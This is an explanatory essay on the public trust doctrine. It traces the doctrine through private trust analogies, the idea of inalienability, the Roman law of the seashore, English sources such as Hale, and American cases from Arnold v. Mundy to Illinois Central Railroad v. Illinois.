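# The public trust doctrine and resources too important to alienate

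## What it means for a state to hold property in trust

The public trust doctrine is the legal rule that a government holds certain resources, above all navigable waters and the land beneath them, as trustee for the public. The rule limits both what private people may do with the water and land and the government's own power to alienate them, meaning to transfer ownership by sale or gift. Lawyers usually trace the idea to Roman law. American state courts adopted it in the early nineteenth century, and the US Supreme Court gave its best-known statement of the doctrine in 1892, when it let Illinois take back the bed of Chicago's harbor from a railroad. Blumm and Engel, in *Proprietary and Sovereign Public Trust Obligations*, point to versions of it in ten other countries, including India, Kenya and Brazil. Callies (2018), in *The Public Trust Doctrine*, found no uniform practice among US states.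 Many have extended the doctrine beyond navigable water to groundwater or wetlands, and a few have extended it to parkland or wildlife.

The word "trust" comes from private law, and the odd features of the public version are easiest to see against the private one.

### A house left to a child

Suppose a mother dies and leaves her house in trust for her eight-year-old son, with her sister as trustee. The will splits ownership between them. The sister gets the title, so her name goes into the land register, she signs the lease if a tenant moves in, and she pays the roofer. The boy is the beneficiary, which means the house is held for his good. Any rent pays for his keep or builds up until he is older.

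The sister owes the boy two main duties, loyalty and care. Loyalty means she must manage the house for his benefit, not her own. She may not live there rent-free or sell it to her husband at a discount. Care means she must look after the house as a sensible person looks after someone else's property, by insuring it, fixing leaks, and not leaving it empty for years. Lawyers call duties of this kind fiduciary. If she breaks them, someone acting for the boy can go to court. The judge can order her to repay the loss with her own money, block a sale, or replace her as trustee. If she has already sold the house improperly to a buyer who knew about the trust, the judge can usually undo the sale.

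But she can normally sell the house, provided the sale is proper. If the foundations are failing and the neighbors are moving away, good care may require selling, and the money then replaces the house in the trust. Unless the mother's will directs otherwise, private trust law protects the value of the boy's property rather than the particular house. The public trust doctrine is stricter on this point, at least where courts apply it in full.

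### When the trustee is a government

A state can hold a tidal river in trust much as a person can hold a house in trust for someone else. In *The Public Trust Doctrine as a Tool for Environmental Justice*, Wood and Billick apply the terms of private trusts to the state almost unchanged. The state is a trustee with fiduciary duties, and the beneficiaries are all members of present and future generations. A trustee may not favor some beneficiaries over others, so a government may not prefer an industry to the people who live beside its plants, or one part of the public to another. In 2024, a Louisiana appeals court accepted part of this view. It agreed that the state's trust duty includes analyzing environmental justice (roughly, whether pollution falls hardest on poor and minority communities) before issuing a permit, but it let the disputed permits stand.

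In England, if a house is held in trust for a child and nobody else has an interest in it, the child can end the trust on coming of age and take the house outright. The public can't do the same with a river, because the state also holds the water for people who aren't born yet and can't agree to end the trust. Even a majority of today's voters is only a fraction of the beneficiaries.

The sister can look to the will to learn what she may do, but nobody wrote a will for the river, so judges have had to find the trust's terms elsewhere. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lakefront and the Confoundments of the Public Trust Doctrine*, Joseph Kearney and Thomas Merrill read the Chicago decision as resting on the idea that Illinois received its navigable waters when it joined the union, on the implicit condition that it would hold them for the public. Pennsylvania's judges had a constitutional clause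 on the environment. In a 2013 case that Wood and Billick discuss, a plurality of the state's supreme court named "the people" as the party who had set up the trust and treated the clause as a record of rights that the people already had.

Many questions that a will would normally settle are still open, and Kearney and Merrill go through them using Illinois as their example. The state's supreme court decided in 1896 that the trustee was the legislature, because it represents both the state, which has the title, and the public, which has the benefit. Illinois courts at first let only the attorney general sue to enforce the trust, but later let any taxpayer do so. Decisions also differ on how closely judges should review what the legislature did. Some give it almost complete freedom, while others come close to the most demanding review that American courts use. Kearney and Merrill doubt that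 these questions have principled answers.

They may be right, if the test is whether the doctrine works like the rest of trust law. The smaller part of the analogy that has mattered in practice is that people other than the government have a claim on the property, and that a court may hear them when the government mishandles it. Sax (1970) took up the idea in *The Public Trust Doctrine in Natural Resource Law* when citizens had begun to sue the agencies whose job was to protect the public interest, and several dozen such suits began while he was writing.

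### Three restrictions on one beach

When a court or a statute puts a resource "in trust", it may be imposing any of several different limits, which people often fail to distinguish. The Supreme Court of India grouped three of them together in a judgment that appears in Supreme Court Observer's *Application of the Doctrine of Public Trust on Artificial Bodies* (2025), repeating a list from one of its earlier cases: trust property must stay open to the general public, may not be sold even for a fair cash price, and must remain fit for particular kinds of use. All three limits may apply to the same piece of land, but they don't have to.

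Suppose a state owns a mile of sandy tidal beach where people swim, dig for clams and walk their dogs. A hotel company offers to buy it at full market price, and the legislature votes to accept.

If the only restriction is a public easement, meaning a public right to use property that continues after the property is sold, the hotel can take title to the beach and borrow against it or resell it, but it can't fence off the sand or turn away swimmers. This kind of right doesn't depend on state ownership. As Blumm and Engel recount, the Minnesota Supreme Court decided in *Lamprey v. Metcalf* (1893) that recreational boating was enough to make a lake navigable, whoever owned its bed, and courts in California, Wisconsin, Montana and several other states adopted the same test. In those states anyone can lawfully row across a lake whose bed is privately owned. But they may have no right to cross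 private land to reach the water, since courts have not widely recognized a right of access. An easement also does not generally oblige the owner to maintain the property, so if a storm strips the sand from the beach, the hotel doesn't have to replace it.

If the restriction is instead a ban on sale, the state remains the owner even if the legislature votes to sell, whatever the price. But a ban on sale alone leaves the state free to do what it likes with the beach, including paving it for a parking lot. Callies describes an Iowa case decided on this distinction. In 2002 the state's supreme court refused to read the doctrine as a bar to cutting timber on public land managed by a county conservation board. The court reasoned that the doctrine was meant to stop states from conveying important natural resources to private parties, and so did not cover how a forest was managed.

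A duty to conserve requires whoever owns the beach to keep it a beach. The owner could not build a parking lot or mine the sand, and might have to repair storm damage. This duty alone would still let the hotel buy the beach, provided the duty passed with the land. New York combines the duty with a ban on sale. Callies notes that under the state's constitution and statutes, its forest preserve is inalienable forever and must stay in its natural state, with no removal of timber for any reason. So the trees that Iowa's conservation board could fell could not have been cut in the New York preserve, although people speak of a public trust in both places.

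A ban on sale protects the public's say in decisions that an easement and a duty to conserve leave open, such as whether to build a pier, what to do when the sea rises, and whether to let in a fish farm. If the hotel bought the beach subject to both duties, the swimmers could still swim and the sand would still be there, but the hotel's board would make those decisions instead of a legislature that voters can replace.

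### The inalienability rule

The standard term in legal theory for the ban on sale is inalienability. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, start from an entitlement, a claim that the state will back, whether to a house, to silence or to clean air. Once the law has decided who has the entitlement, it must also decide how to protect it, and they distinguish three ways of doing so.

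Under a property rule, anyone who wants something must buy it at a price its holder accepts. Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy it without the holder's consent by paying a price that a public body sets. "Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability" gives the example of a tract with 1,000 owners, each of whom values a parcel at $8,000, next to a town whose 100,000 residents would each pay $100 for a park there. The land is worth $8 million to the owners and $10 million to the town, but a few owners who hold out for a bigger share can prevent the purchase. If the town can take the land at an officially set price, those owners can no longer block the park.

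Under an inalienability rule, the law forbids a transfer even when the owner and the buyer both want it. The same object can fall under all three rules in different circumstances. A house is usually sold by agreement, but the government can take it for compensation, and a sale is void if the owner was too drunk to understand it. Inalienability comes in degrees, since Calabresi and Melamed include preconditions for a valid sale as well as outright bans. A state that could sell the imagined beach only after a public hearing and a two-thirds vote would be under a mild inalienability rule.

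Most of their examples concern private people who might sell their freedom, a kidney or a baby. The beach is a stranger case because the willing seller is the government, and the people the rule protects have no deed and no part in the negotiation. Even the easement contains a small inalienability rule, since the state can sell the hotel the sand but not the public's right to walk on it. Courts have given several reasons why a legal system would refuse a bargain that both sides want, and those reasons don't all lead to the same conclusion.

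### What a state may sell

Governments sell property all the time. If a county no longer needs an office building, it can generally declare the building surplus and sell or lease it, and the main legal hurdle, as Callies describes it, may be a statute that calls for a public auction. Lawyers say that the county holds the building in a proprietary capacity, much as a company would, and that a state holds the bed of a navigable river in a sovereign capacity, as something that came to it because it is a government. The ban on sale belongs to sovereign holding. Not every judge has accepted the distinction. Three justices dissented in the Chicago case, and their opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, treats a state's power to grant land under navigable water as no less complete than its power over its other public land. (Blumm and Engel use the same two words differently. For them the "proprietary"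 doctrine covers land that the state owns, and the "sovereign" doctrine covers public rights that persist whoever the owner is.)

In a loose sense, a government holds everything it has for its citizens, and Callies complains that courts and scholars keep confusing that truism with the public trust doctrine. By his count, nineteen states have arguably extended some kind of public trust beyond water, but few did so by expressly extending the common-law rule. Most only noted in passing that the state held some resource "in public trust". Alaska's supreme court extended its doctrine to wildlife and minerals in 1998, then wrote a year later that the state's authority over them was only trust-like. Property held in trust only in the loose sense can usually still be sold or mined.

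Parks are harder to classify than lakebeds. A state got its lakebeds at statehood, but it may have bought a park, received it as a gift or condemned the land for it, with or without a promise to keep it a park. Kearney and Merrill see no theory that would explain why parks, or only some parks, belong in the same class as navigable water, though they would like some legal check on local politicians who want to build on parkland. New York's courts, without such a theory, have since the nineteenth century treated parkland as trust property once a public body has dedicated it to that use. Under that approach, property can enter the class because a government chose to put it there, and what kind of property it is matters less.

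India's Supreme Court reasoned in the 2025 judgment that the public trust doctrine also covers artificial bodies of water if people made them out of natural resources and they benefit the environment. The case concerned Futala Lake in Nagpur, which a local ruler built in 1799 to supply water for irrigation. A citizens' group objected to a musical fountain, a floating restaurant and an artificial banyan tree on the water. The court found that the lake was not a wetland under the statute because it was man-made. According to Supreme Court Observer, the court still dismissed the group's appeal and let the fountain and the tree stay as temporary structures, but kept in force a direction against permanent ones.

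The doctrine developed around water, and courts that have extended it have mostly kept to natural resources. Some writers now want to apply it, or something like it, much more widely. *Extending the Public Trust Doctrine* proposes it for culturally significant works of art. Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026) would place artificial intelligence under purpose trusts, which serve a stated aim instead of named people. Those trusts would need a founding document, so they are related to the doctrine but not an example of it. An AI capability is something an AI system can do, such as finding flaws in software. People made it, no state received it on joining a union, and private companies built many of the systems that have it. The earlier Indian case gave two reasons for keeping air, water and forests out of private hands: they are gifts of nature, and they matter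 so much to the people as a whole that private ownership would be unjustified. An AI capability might matter that much, but it is not a gift of nature, and it is unclear whether importance alone is enough.

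## The Roman seashore and the New Jersey oyster bed

The idea that nature gave some things to everyone is much older than the Indian cases. Its usual source is a single sentence in the Institutes, a textbook for first-year law students that the emperor Justinian issued in Constantinople in AD 533. The sentence lists air, running water, the sea and therefore the seashore as things that by natural law "belong to all men" (translated by Scott, 1932, *Justinian's Institutes*).

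Justinian's compilers took that sentence, with small changes, from Marcian, a jurist who wrote about three centuries earlier, in the early third century. Marcian's version survives in the Digest (1.8.2), a much larger collection of extracts from legal writers that Justinian commissioned for advanced students. Most of what historians know about how the law of the shore worked in practice comes from the Digest. Ruhl and McGinn (2020), in *The Roman Public Trust Doctrine*, complain that defenders of the doctrine's Roman pedigree rarely consult it, and that critics have picked passages from it without asking who wrote them or when.

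### The Roman classes of things

The second book of the Institutes classifies things by who, if anyone, can own them. It begins with things common to all (*res communes*): the air, running water, the sea and the shore, which reaches inland as far as the highest winter tide. Nobody, including the state, owns the ground of the shore, but anyone may go onto it, haul in nets and dry them there, or build a house for shelter.

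Public things, *res publicae*, belonged to the Roman people as a political body. The Institutes give rivers and harbors as examples, and everyone could fish in them. River banks and their trees belonged to the neighboring landowner, but any boatman could tie a rope to a tree and unload cargo on the bank, a right that would now count as a public easement. Elsewhere the jurists divided public things by purpose. Some property earned money for the people, and the state could deal with it much as a private owner would. Other property, such as public baths, was for public use, and Ruhl and McGinn report that the state could not alienate it.

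The Institutes then list what belongs to a town, such as its theater and racecourse, and what belongs to nobody because it falls under divine law, such as temples and city walls. The plainest ban on sale in these pages covers property consecrated to God, which Justinian had forbidden anyone to sell or mortgage except to ransom captives. The ground under a temple stayed sacred even after the temple was gone. The Institutes contain nothing so explicit about the shore. Everything else belongs to individuals, including any fish they catch in the sea and any gem they pick up on the beach.

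Marcian's list in the Digest leaves out public things, although he calls rivers and harbors public a few lines later. Most scholars blame a careless copyist. Dursi (2024), in *Res Communes Omnium*, suspects instead that the compilers cut the words because the extract just before had already used them. Dursi also thinks that Marcian meant his list of four common things to be complete, because he added "and other similar things" when he described the property of towns but not when he listed air, running water, sea and shore. If Dursi is right about this, someone who wants to add a new resource to the common things can't claim that Marcian left the list open.

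The idea that the sea is common to everyone was familiar long before any jurist wrote it down. In a comedy by Plautus from about 190 BC, a fisherman nets a trunk full of valuables from a shipwreck and refuses to give it up. He argues that because the sea is common, anything he catches in it is his, just as a fish would be. The argument fails because the trunk already has an owner. Dursi argues that the joke works only if ordinary theatergoers already knew that a fish belongs to whoever catches it.

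### A villa on the sand

By the end of the Roman Republic, rich families had lined the coast of central Italy with villas. Frier (2019), in *The Roman Origins of the Public Trust Doctrine*, argues that the doctrine began with the jurists' efforts to regulate these villas. Builders had recently discovered concrete that set under water, so a house could extend over the sea on piles. Some villas had fishponds big enough to supply local markets. In an extract reprinted in the blog post *The Roman public trust doctrine* (2019), Frier suggests that the ponds may have brought the owners into conflict with local fishermen.

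Pomponius, a jurist of the second century, wrote that anyone building on the shore or in the sea needed a decree from the praetor, the magistrate in charge of the courts. He added that if the work got in other people's way, they could stop it by force, since the builder had no civil action to make them let it continue. Celsus, writing a little earlier, held that no one should be allowed to sink piles that made the shore or the sea worse for others to use. But Ulpian, the most influential jurist of the early third century, wrote that a person who simply objected to building on the shore had no right to prevent it, and could at most demand security against damage.

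Dursi, who collects these texts, concludes that people could generally build freely on the shore but needed authorization to build on public land. Frier thinks the jurists required public permission on the shore as well, and Pomponius's wording supports Frier's reading. Still, permission seems to have depended on whether the building would harm other users, and no jurist in this group suggests that Titius had to buy the site.

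Titius would own the finished villa, although in Roman law a building normally belonged to whoever owned the ground. A shop on public land became public property, and the shopkeeper paid the treasury to use it. The shore had no owner who could claim the villa, so the jurists treated building there as a kind of capture. Neratius, another jurist of the early second century, compared the shore to fish and wild animals, which become the property of whoever catches them. Titius could also sell the villa. Asked about the sale of a seaside house with an embankment, the jurist Scaevola replied that the buyer had the same legal position as the seller.

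Titius could not keep people from fishing in front of his house. Ulpian considered this exact case and wrote that the fisherman could sue him for *iniuria*, roughly an affront to the person. He added that villa owners who claimed a right to clear the water in front of their houses had no legal basis for it. Emperors had ruled the same way many times. One of them, Antoninus Pius, told the fishermen of Formiae that nobody could bar them from the shore, as long as they kept clear of the villas and other buildings.

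When the villa fell down, Titius lost the ground. Neratius thought the site became as public as if nobody had built there, provided it looked like a shore again. Marcian compared the ground to a Roman prisoner of war who comes home and recovers his old legal status. If somebody else then built on the same spot, it became theirs. Titius could not use his years of possession to keep the newcomer out because, according to Papinian, long possession did not normally give anyone a right to such places. Titius could also lose the ground to the sea, since Aristo wrote that land the sea covers becomes public, just as a structure built in the sea becomes private.

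Marcian and Dursi disagree about what right Titius had in the meantime. Marcian calls people who build on the shore owners of the soil itself for as long as the building stands. Dursi argues that they had only an unusual form of possession that could never become ownership, because full ownership would have excluded everyone else. Marcian's wording is hard to reconcile with Dursi's argument, but the practical difference is small, since on either view Titius could hold the site while he used it, but neither he nor his heirs could hold it forever.

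### Whether Rome had a public trust

The Roman texts mention no trustee and mostly concern what private people may do to one another on the beach. Ruhl and McGinn found no evidence that a Roman could sue the state over how it managed the shore.

Patrick Deveney drew the harshest conclusion in a 1976 article that Huffman (2015) quotes with approval in *Why Liberating the Public Trust Doctrine Is Bad for the Public*. Deveney called Roman law "innocent of the idea of trusts". He wrote that it gave nobody a remedy when the state handed out land, and that private monopolies exploited every part of the sea and shore worth exploiting. Huffman has also raised two objections, both drawn largely from Deveney and another article of the 1970s. The first is that the common things were common because they were plentiful and in little demand. The second is that until late in the Empire the law did not separate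 the ruler's own property from the public's, which makes it hard to regard the emperor as a trustee of the shore.

Ruhl, who works on natural resources law, and McGinn, a historian of Rome, think that Huffman and Deveney missed half of the evidence. The debate had been about common things, but Ruhl and McGinn think the doctrine is better traced to public property that was open for people to use. Ulpian likened blocking a fisherman to keeping a bather out of the public baths, and gave both victims the same legal action. Ruhl and McGinn infer that the rules for the shore, including the limit on alienation, grew out of the rules for the baths. They conclude that the traditional American doctrine does have Roman roots.

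Ulpian's comparison shows that private people had to leave the shore open, as they did the baths, but it doesn't show that the state was under the same restraint there. He also mentions people who leased fishing rights from the state and could get a court order against anyone who forcibly interfered with them. If the state could lease out fishing, it had some power to let one person in and keep others out, which is closer to Deveney's account.

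The rule about the collapsed villa is better evidence for a limit on the state. Frier reads it as giving the state a right to have the land back, and infers that the state could not permanently transfer the shore to a private owner, although it could do so with ordinary public property. That would be a real inalienability rule. But in Marcian's version, the state does nothing when the villa falls, and the next builder takes the site. This fits land that is open to anyone once the occupant leaves at least as well as it fits land that returns to a landlord.

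Frier concedes that the jurists put no positive duty on the state to protect common things from private takers, though he thinks creating the class arguably implied one. He calls the result "a sort of equitable trust", which seems generous. The Romans did leave the shore open and keep private claims to it temporary, and both features survive in the American doctrine. But the idea that a public official must manage the shore for other people, and that those people can take the official to court, must have another source.

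Roman law and the modern doctrine differ even more when the resource is air. Recent lawsuits have asked American courts to treat the atmosphere as trust property and order governments to cut greenhouse gas emissions, and their supporters point to the word "air" in the Institutes. Ruhl and McGinn think the jurists probably meant air as a space, because Ulpian mentions it alongside the right to catch birds. When smoke from a cheese shop bothered the people in the building above, the jurist Aristo treated it as a dispute between neighbors. The supporters' case rests on five premises, and Ruhl and McGinn find Roman support for two: that air can be trust property, and that this has some consequences for the state. They find none for a duty to future generations, a duty to protect the atmosphere from serious harm, or letting judges enforce either duty.

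Sax also changed his view of the doctrine's Roman pedigree. In a 1971 book, he wrote that the Roman Empire had a theory known as the doctrine of the public trust. By 1980 he had decided that Roman law was not the place to look for the core of the idea.

Later lawyers had already used the Roman law of the shore for purposes no Roman had in mind. Medieval Venice stood on piles in a lagoon, and its jurists argued from the villa cases that a city in the sea belongs to those who build it, so Venice owed nothing to the Holy Roman Emperor. In 1609 the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius used the Roman idea of common things to argue that Spain and Portugal could not own the sea routes to the Indies. The English adapted the law in a more modest way, and their version reached New Jersey.

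### Fish weirs, Bracton and Hale

The usual English history begins with a clause of Magna Carta, number 23 in the 1225 version. It ordered the removal of fish weirs, fixed traps set across a current, from the Thames, the Medway and the rest of England. Weirs obstruct boats as well as fish, so later lawyers found in the clause a public right to navigate, and sometimes a public right to fish.

Huffman traces the clause to a quarrel between the king and landowners upstream, whose private fisheries lost fish to the king's weirs. Young (2021), in *The Public Trust Doctrine: A Cracked Foundation*, agrees that the barons gained from the clause and the common people did not. The clause also exempts weirs on the sea coast, which makes it a strange authority for public rights on a beach. Clause 16 limited the king's power to close off rivers for his own sport. In the eighteenth century William Blackstone,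 whose *Commentaries* most early American lawyers had studied, read Magna Carta as forbidding the king to create new private fisheries in public rivers.

A few decades after Magna Carta, the treatise on English law attributed to the judge Henry de Bracton copied Justinian's classes almost word for word, listing the shore as common to all and rivers and harbors as public. This was a doubtful description of who owned the English coast. Huffman notes that the Crown had held private title to the foreshore, the strip between high and low tide, since the Norman Conquest, and transferred much of it to private owners over the following centuries. The treatise mattered later because American judges took it as evidence that the Roman rules had become English law.

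Matthew Hale, an English chief justice, gave a more usable account in *De Jure Maris*, a treatise on the law of the sea written in about 1670. He distinguished two kinds of right in the same tidal water. The *jus privatum* was the private title to the soil beneath. The law presumed that the king held this title, but he could grant it to a subject. The *jus publicum* was the public's right to use the water, above all for sailing, and a grant of the soil did not end that right. A lord who received tidal riverbed from the king therefore owned the soil but could not block ships.

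Hale's rule is a public easement, like the swimmers' right on the imagined beach. Hale thought the public could ordinarily fish in tidal water, but he accepted an exception that matters for oysters: a particular subject might have acquired an exclusive fishery there by grant or very long use.

Huffman doubts that the presumption in favor of the king had anything to do with the public. Many families had held tidal land for generations without papers proving an old royal grant. If the law presumed that such land was the king's, the Crown could take it and sell it again, and Huffman writes that it did so where the tactic worked. Even on this cynical account, the presumption left a useful rule that tidal land had a single default owner, who was also the government, and that anyone else had to show title.

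The English rules also limited only the king. By the time the American colonies had their own courts, English lawyers generally held that a royal grant alone could not extinguish the public's rights in navigable water, but that an act of Parliament could. Ryan (2020), in *A Short History of the Public Trust Doctrine*, writes that the doctrine began as an affirmation of the sovereign's authority over certain resources and became, mostly in the last century, a recognition of its responsibility to protect them. The English rules fit the first half of that history well. Whether they could support the second half depended on what happened to the limit on the king once America no longer had a king.

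### Arnold's oysters

American courts were using Roman law on water before independence. In *Harrison v. Sterett* (1774), a Maryland landowner complained that boats could not reach his land because his neighbor had filled in part of the Patapsco River with sand and stones. The court cited the Institutes for the view that river banks and the seashore are public. His claim failed because obstructing a public river was a wrong to everyone, and a private person could sue over it only by proving some special injury of his own, which he had not done.

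Lawyers often treat *Arnold v. Mundy*, which New Jersey's supreme court decided in 1821, as the first American public trust case. Arnold had a farm on the Raritan River at Perth Amboy. He planted oysters in the tidal water in front of it, marked the bed with stakes, and regarded the oysters as his crop. Mundy came with boats and took some, claiming that anyone in New Jersey could. Arnold sued him for trespass. That action protects possession of land, so Arnold had to show that this part of the riverbed was his.

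Arnold's claim went back to 1664, when Charles II granted the territory that became New Jersey to his brother, the Duke of York. The duke passed it on, and the eastern half eventually came to a group of investors, the proprietors of East Jersey, whose successors were still selling land in the nineteenth century. Arnold traced his title to them. If the king had owned the riverbed and given it to the duke with the rest of the territory, the proprietors could sell it to Arnold.

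Chief Justice Andrew Kirkpatrick rejected this. Arnold's farm stopped at the high-water mark, so owning the farm did not give him the bed. He needed a separate title to it, and Kirkpatrick thought that the proprietors had never had one to give. He reasoned that some property is divided among individuals, while some, including tidal rivers, the soil beneath them and the fish in them, stays undivided for everyone's use. The king had held the rivers, soil and fish to protect and regulate that common use. He passed them to the duke as part of the power to govern the colony, and the proprietors gave that power back to the Crown in 1702. At the Revolution the king's rights went to the people of New Jersey.

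Ruhl and McGinn point out that Kirkpatrick never cites the passage about things common to all, although his opinion is supposed to have brought the Roman law of the seashore into American law. He cites Bracton, quoting Justinian, for the passage that makes rivers and harbors public and therefore open to everyone for fishing. That passage suited his purpose better because in the Roman scheme nobody owned the shore, whereas a river belonged to the people as a political body, and Kirkpatrick needed an owner whose rights would defeat Arnold's claim to the oyster bed.

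Kirkpatrick then went further than the case required. He wrote that the legislature could build harbors and docks, reclaim land from the water, and improve the oyster beds, either at public expense or by letting private people do the work in return for tolls or a temporary exclusive use. But it could not make an outright grant of the state's waters that took away the common right of all its citizens. He thought a free people would not put up with such a grant for long.

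Kirkpatrick turned a limit on the king into a limit on an elected legislature, a rule found in neither Hale nor Bracton. In Hale's account, the public kept its right to sail over land that the king had sold, but in England Parliament could take even that right away. Kirkpatrick gave little authority for the change beyond the law of nature and the idea of a well-ordered society. He was also not entirely consistent, because he wrote that the people now held both the title and the use and might dispose of them as they thought fit. New Jersey had not granted the bed to Arnold or to anyone else, so the outcome did not depend on what the legislature could sell.

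The argument for Kirkpatrick's extension is that if the people are the owners and the legislature only acts for them, a legislature that sells a whole river gives away something it was supposed to look after, and the next legislature can't easily get it back. The argument against it is that voters can remove legislators but could never remove Charles II, so a rule that made sense for a king may only get in the way of a government that answers to the public. New Jersey's courts soon accepted the argument against it.

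### The same waters before the Supreme Court

Kirkpatrick's decision did not end the proprietors' claims. A few years later New Jersey passed a law that let people obtain exclusive oyster grounds from the state, and a man named Martin held one in the waters off Perth Amboy. Waddell, who held title from the proprietors, sued for about a hundred acres of land under the same waters. The dispute reached the US Supreme Court as *Martin v. Waddell* in 1842.

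Chief Justice Roger Taney decided the case for Martin. He wrote that the people of each state became sovereign at the Revolution and, as sovereign, held the navigable waters and the soil beneath them for their own common use, subject only to the rights they later gave up in the Constitution. Taney declined to settle whether an English king could still make a private grant of such land after Magna Carta, a question the lawyers had argued at length. He relied instead on what Charles II had meant to convey in 1664, concluding that the riverbeds went to the duke as part of the government of a colony and were never meant to be his private property. Taney also gave weight to *Arnold v. Mundy* because New Jersey's own court had ruled on the same charter two decades earlier.

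Martin v. Waddell is a peculiar precedent for keeping oyster beds open to the public, because the winner had a private bed. Waddell lost because his exclusive right came from the king through the proprietors, while Martin kept his because it came from the state. Justice Smith Thompson raised this problem in his dissent. If the king had held the land in trust for all his subjects and could not sell it, Thompson could not understand how New Jersey had acquired it free of the trust and could grant it to individuals for their exclusive use.

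Thompson's objection is hard to answer if the trust forbids all private rights in the bed. Kirkpatrick might have replied that an oyster lease is the kind of limited private use he had allowed, and that a bed of a few acres leaves the rest of the bay open. Taney did not make this argument. He treated the state as the successor to the king and wrote very little about what the state may not do. He didn't rely on Roman law either. Ruhl and McGinn note that none of the Supreme Court's leading nineteenth-century cases, from *Martin v. Waddell* to the Chicago decision, cites it.

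New Jersey's ban on sale lasted about thirty years. Landowners along the tidal rivers had long been building wharves and filling in the flats in front of their property, and towns and railroads wanted more wharves and filled land. In *Gough v. Bell*, which went through the state's courts between 1850 and 1852, the judges accepted that local custom could make shore owners the owners of tidal land they reclaimed. They also rejected Kirkpatrick's view that the legislature could not grant such land away, holding that it had the same power to do so as Parliament.

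The state's highest court went further in 1870, in *Stevens v. Paterson and Newark Railroad*. It held that the legislature could give a railroad the tidal strip in front of someone's land without paying the landowner, because the strip belonged to the state. The rule that had kept Arnold from owning the riverbed now helped the state convey riverbeds to companies. Kirkpatrick's opinion had more influence outside New Jersey. Justice Stephen Field relied on it in the Chicago case in 1892. By then, New Jersey had been selling and leasing its tidal land through a state board for more than twenty years.

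## Chicago's harbor: Illinois Central Railroad v. Illinois

In April 1869 the Illinois legislature granted a railroad company more than 1,000 acres of the bed of Lake Michigan, just off downtown Chicago. A new legislature repealed the grant in 1873. The company argued that it already owned the land and that Illinois could not take it back. In 1892 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Illinois Central Railroad v. Illinois* that the state could take it back, because the state had held the lakebed in trust for the public and had no power to give up control of it permanently.

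### A railroad built in the water

The Illinois Central had been running trains over the lake since the 1850s. Waves were damaging the shore, and in 1852 Chicago let the company bring its line into town along the waterfront on the condition that it build a breakwater there and maintain it forever. The company laid its tracks on piles in the water, in places about 300 feet from land. Farther north, it bought lots on the shore and filled in the shallows in front of them for a depot and piers.

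Ships used the narrow Chicago River, which was badly overcrowded by the late 1860s. Most people agreed that the city needed a second harbor out in the lake, but nobody was sure who owned the lakebed. Kearney and Merrill (2004), in *The Origins of the American Public Trust Doctrine*, found that the city, the state, the federal government and the railroad each had a plausible claim. Private investors asked the legislature for the land in 1867 but failed to get it. In January 1869 a Chicago representative introduced a bill to give it to the city, which would hold it "in trust forever" and could lease but not sell it. Later that month, the railroad produced a substitute bill that gave the same land to the railroad. Governor John Palmer vetoed the substitute, and the legislature overrode him by 52 votes to 31 in the House and 14 to 11 in the Senate.

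The act gave the company the lakebed "in fee", meaning as full owner, for a mile east of its tracks and breakwater, but with conditions that mattered a great deal in the later argument. The company could never sell the land. It had to pay the state a share of the gross receipts from the land, set by its charter at no less than 7 percent. It got no right to obstruct the harbor or impair public navigation, and the legislature could still regulate what it charged ships to use its docks. The act also sold a piece of lakefront park to the Illinois Central and two other railroads for $800,000, payable to the city, as the site for a new depot. The company paid nothing up front for the lakebed, though later writers have sometimes taken the $800,000 for the price of the harbor.

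Justice Stephen Field wrote for the majority in 1892 that the land was as large as all the merchandise docks along the Thames in London and twice the size of the port of Marseilles.

### The repeal and the company's answer

The grant had little physical effect on the harbor. Chicago's council refused to recognize the first payment for the depot site, and a federal judge blocked construction there in the summer of 1869. In 1872 the company settled another federal lawsuit by agreeing to build no farther into the lake than a line approved by the War Department, which left it a modest strip around its existing works.

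By 1873 crop prices had fallen, and farmers across the Midwest blamed the railroads for charging too much to carry grain. The Illinois House voted 127 to 5 to repeal the act, and the Senate voted 31 to 11. Kearney and Merrill regard the repeal as mostly symbolic, a rebuke to the railroads from a legislature that had no other plan for building a harbor.

The company's lawyers had a strong reply based on the US Constitution, which forbids states to pass laws that impair the obligation of contracts. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), the Supreme Court had held that this clause protects a completed grant of land from repeal. If the lakebed was ordinary state property, the company had owned it since 1869 and held a vested right, meaning one that a later law couldn't take away. Oddly, neither the majority nor the dissent in 1892 cited *Fletcher*, and Kearney and Merrill suspect that the omission has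 kept later readers from seeing what the two sides disagreed about.

The state sued in 1883 to settle who owned what. Justice John Marshall Harlan heard the case in a lower federal court, as Supreme Court justices then sometimes did, and ruled for the state on the lakebed in 1888. Chief Justice Melville Fuller, who had represented the city in the case, and Justice Samuel Blatchford, who owned stock in the railroad, did not take part in the appeal. Harlan took part in reviewing his own decision, and his vote was needed for the four-to-three majority.

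The company lost less than the case's reputation suggests. It kept its tracks but lost the open water where it hadn't built. It could also keep its piers if they extended only as far as necessary for ships to reach them. A lower court later found that the piers met this condition, and the Supreme Court agreed in 1902.

### Why the state could not give up the harbor

Field first had to show that Illinois owned the lakebed. English law gave the Crown the soil under tidal water, but Lake Michigan has almost no tide. Field reasoned that English judges had used the tide as a convenient sign that water was navigable, because in England the two nearly always went together. The rule was meant to keep navigable water free from private obstruction, and that purpose applied equally to a lake with more shipping than many seacoasts. So Illinois had owned the bed since it became a state in 1818, subject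 to the same trust as land under tidal water.

He then argued that this ownership differed from a state's ownership of land it means to sell. Illinois held the lakebed in trust for its people, so that they could sail, trade and fish there without private interference. It could carry out that trust only by managing the property, which required keeping control of it. Granting away the harbor would therefore mean resigning as trustee, which Field thought a state could not do. He compared the trust to the police power, the state's general authority to keep order. A state may let a city exercise some of that power for a while, but can always take it back.

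On its own, this reasoning would forbid any private wharf on public lakebed, and courts had been approving such wharves for decades. Field therefore allowed two exceptions. A state may grant a parcel for something that helps the public use the water, such as a dock or pier, or if the grant causes no "substantial impairment of the public interest in the lands and waters remaining". In Field's view, the 1869 grant met neither condition, because it covered nearly all of the harbor's lakebed and let the company decide what to do with it.

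Field admitted that he knew of no case in which a court had held a grant like this one invalid. He thought this was because no state had ever let a private corporation take over the harbor of a great city. He quoted *Arnold v. Mundy* at length, possibly without knowing that New Jersey's own courts had abandoned it. The trust argument, the most important idea in the case, came mainly from the brief that Chicago's lawyer filed. The railroad did not answer the argument in either of its two long briefs.

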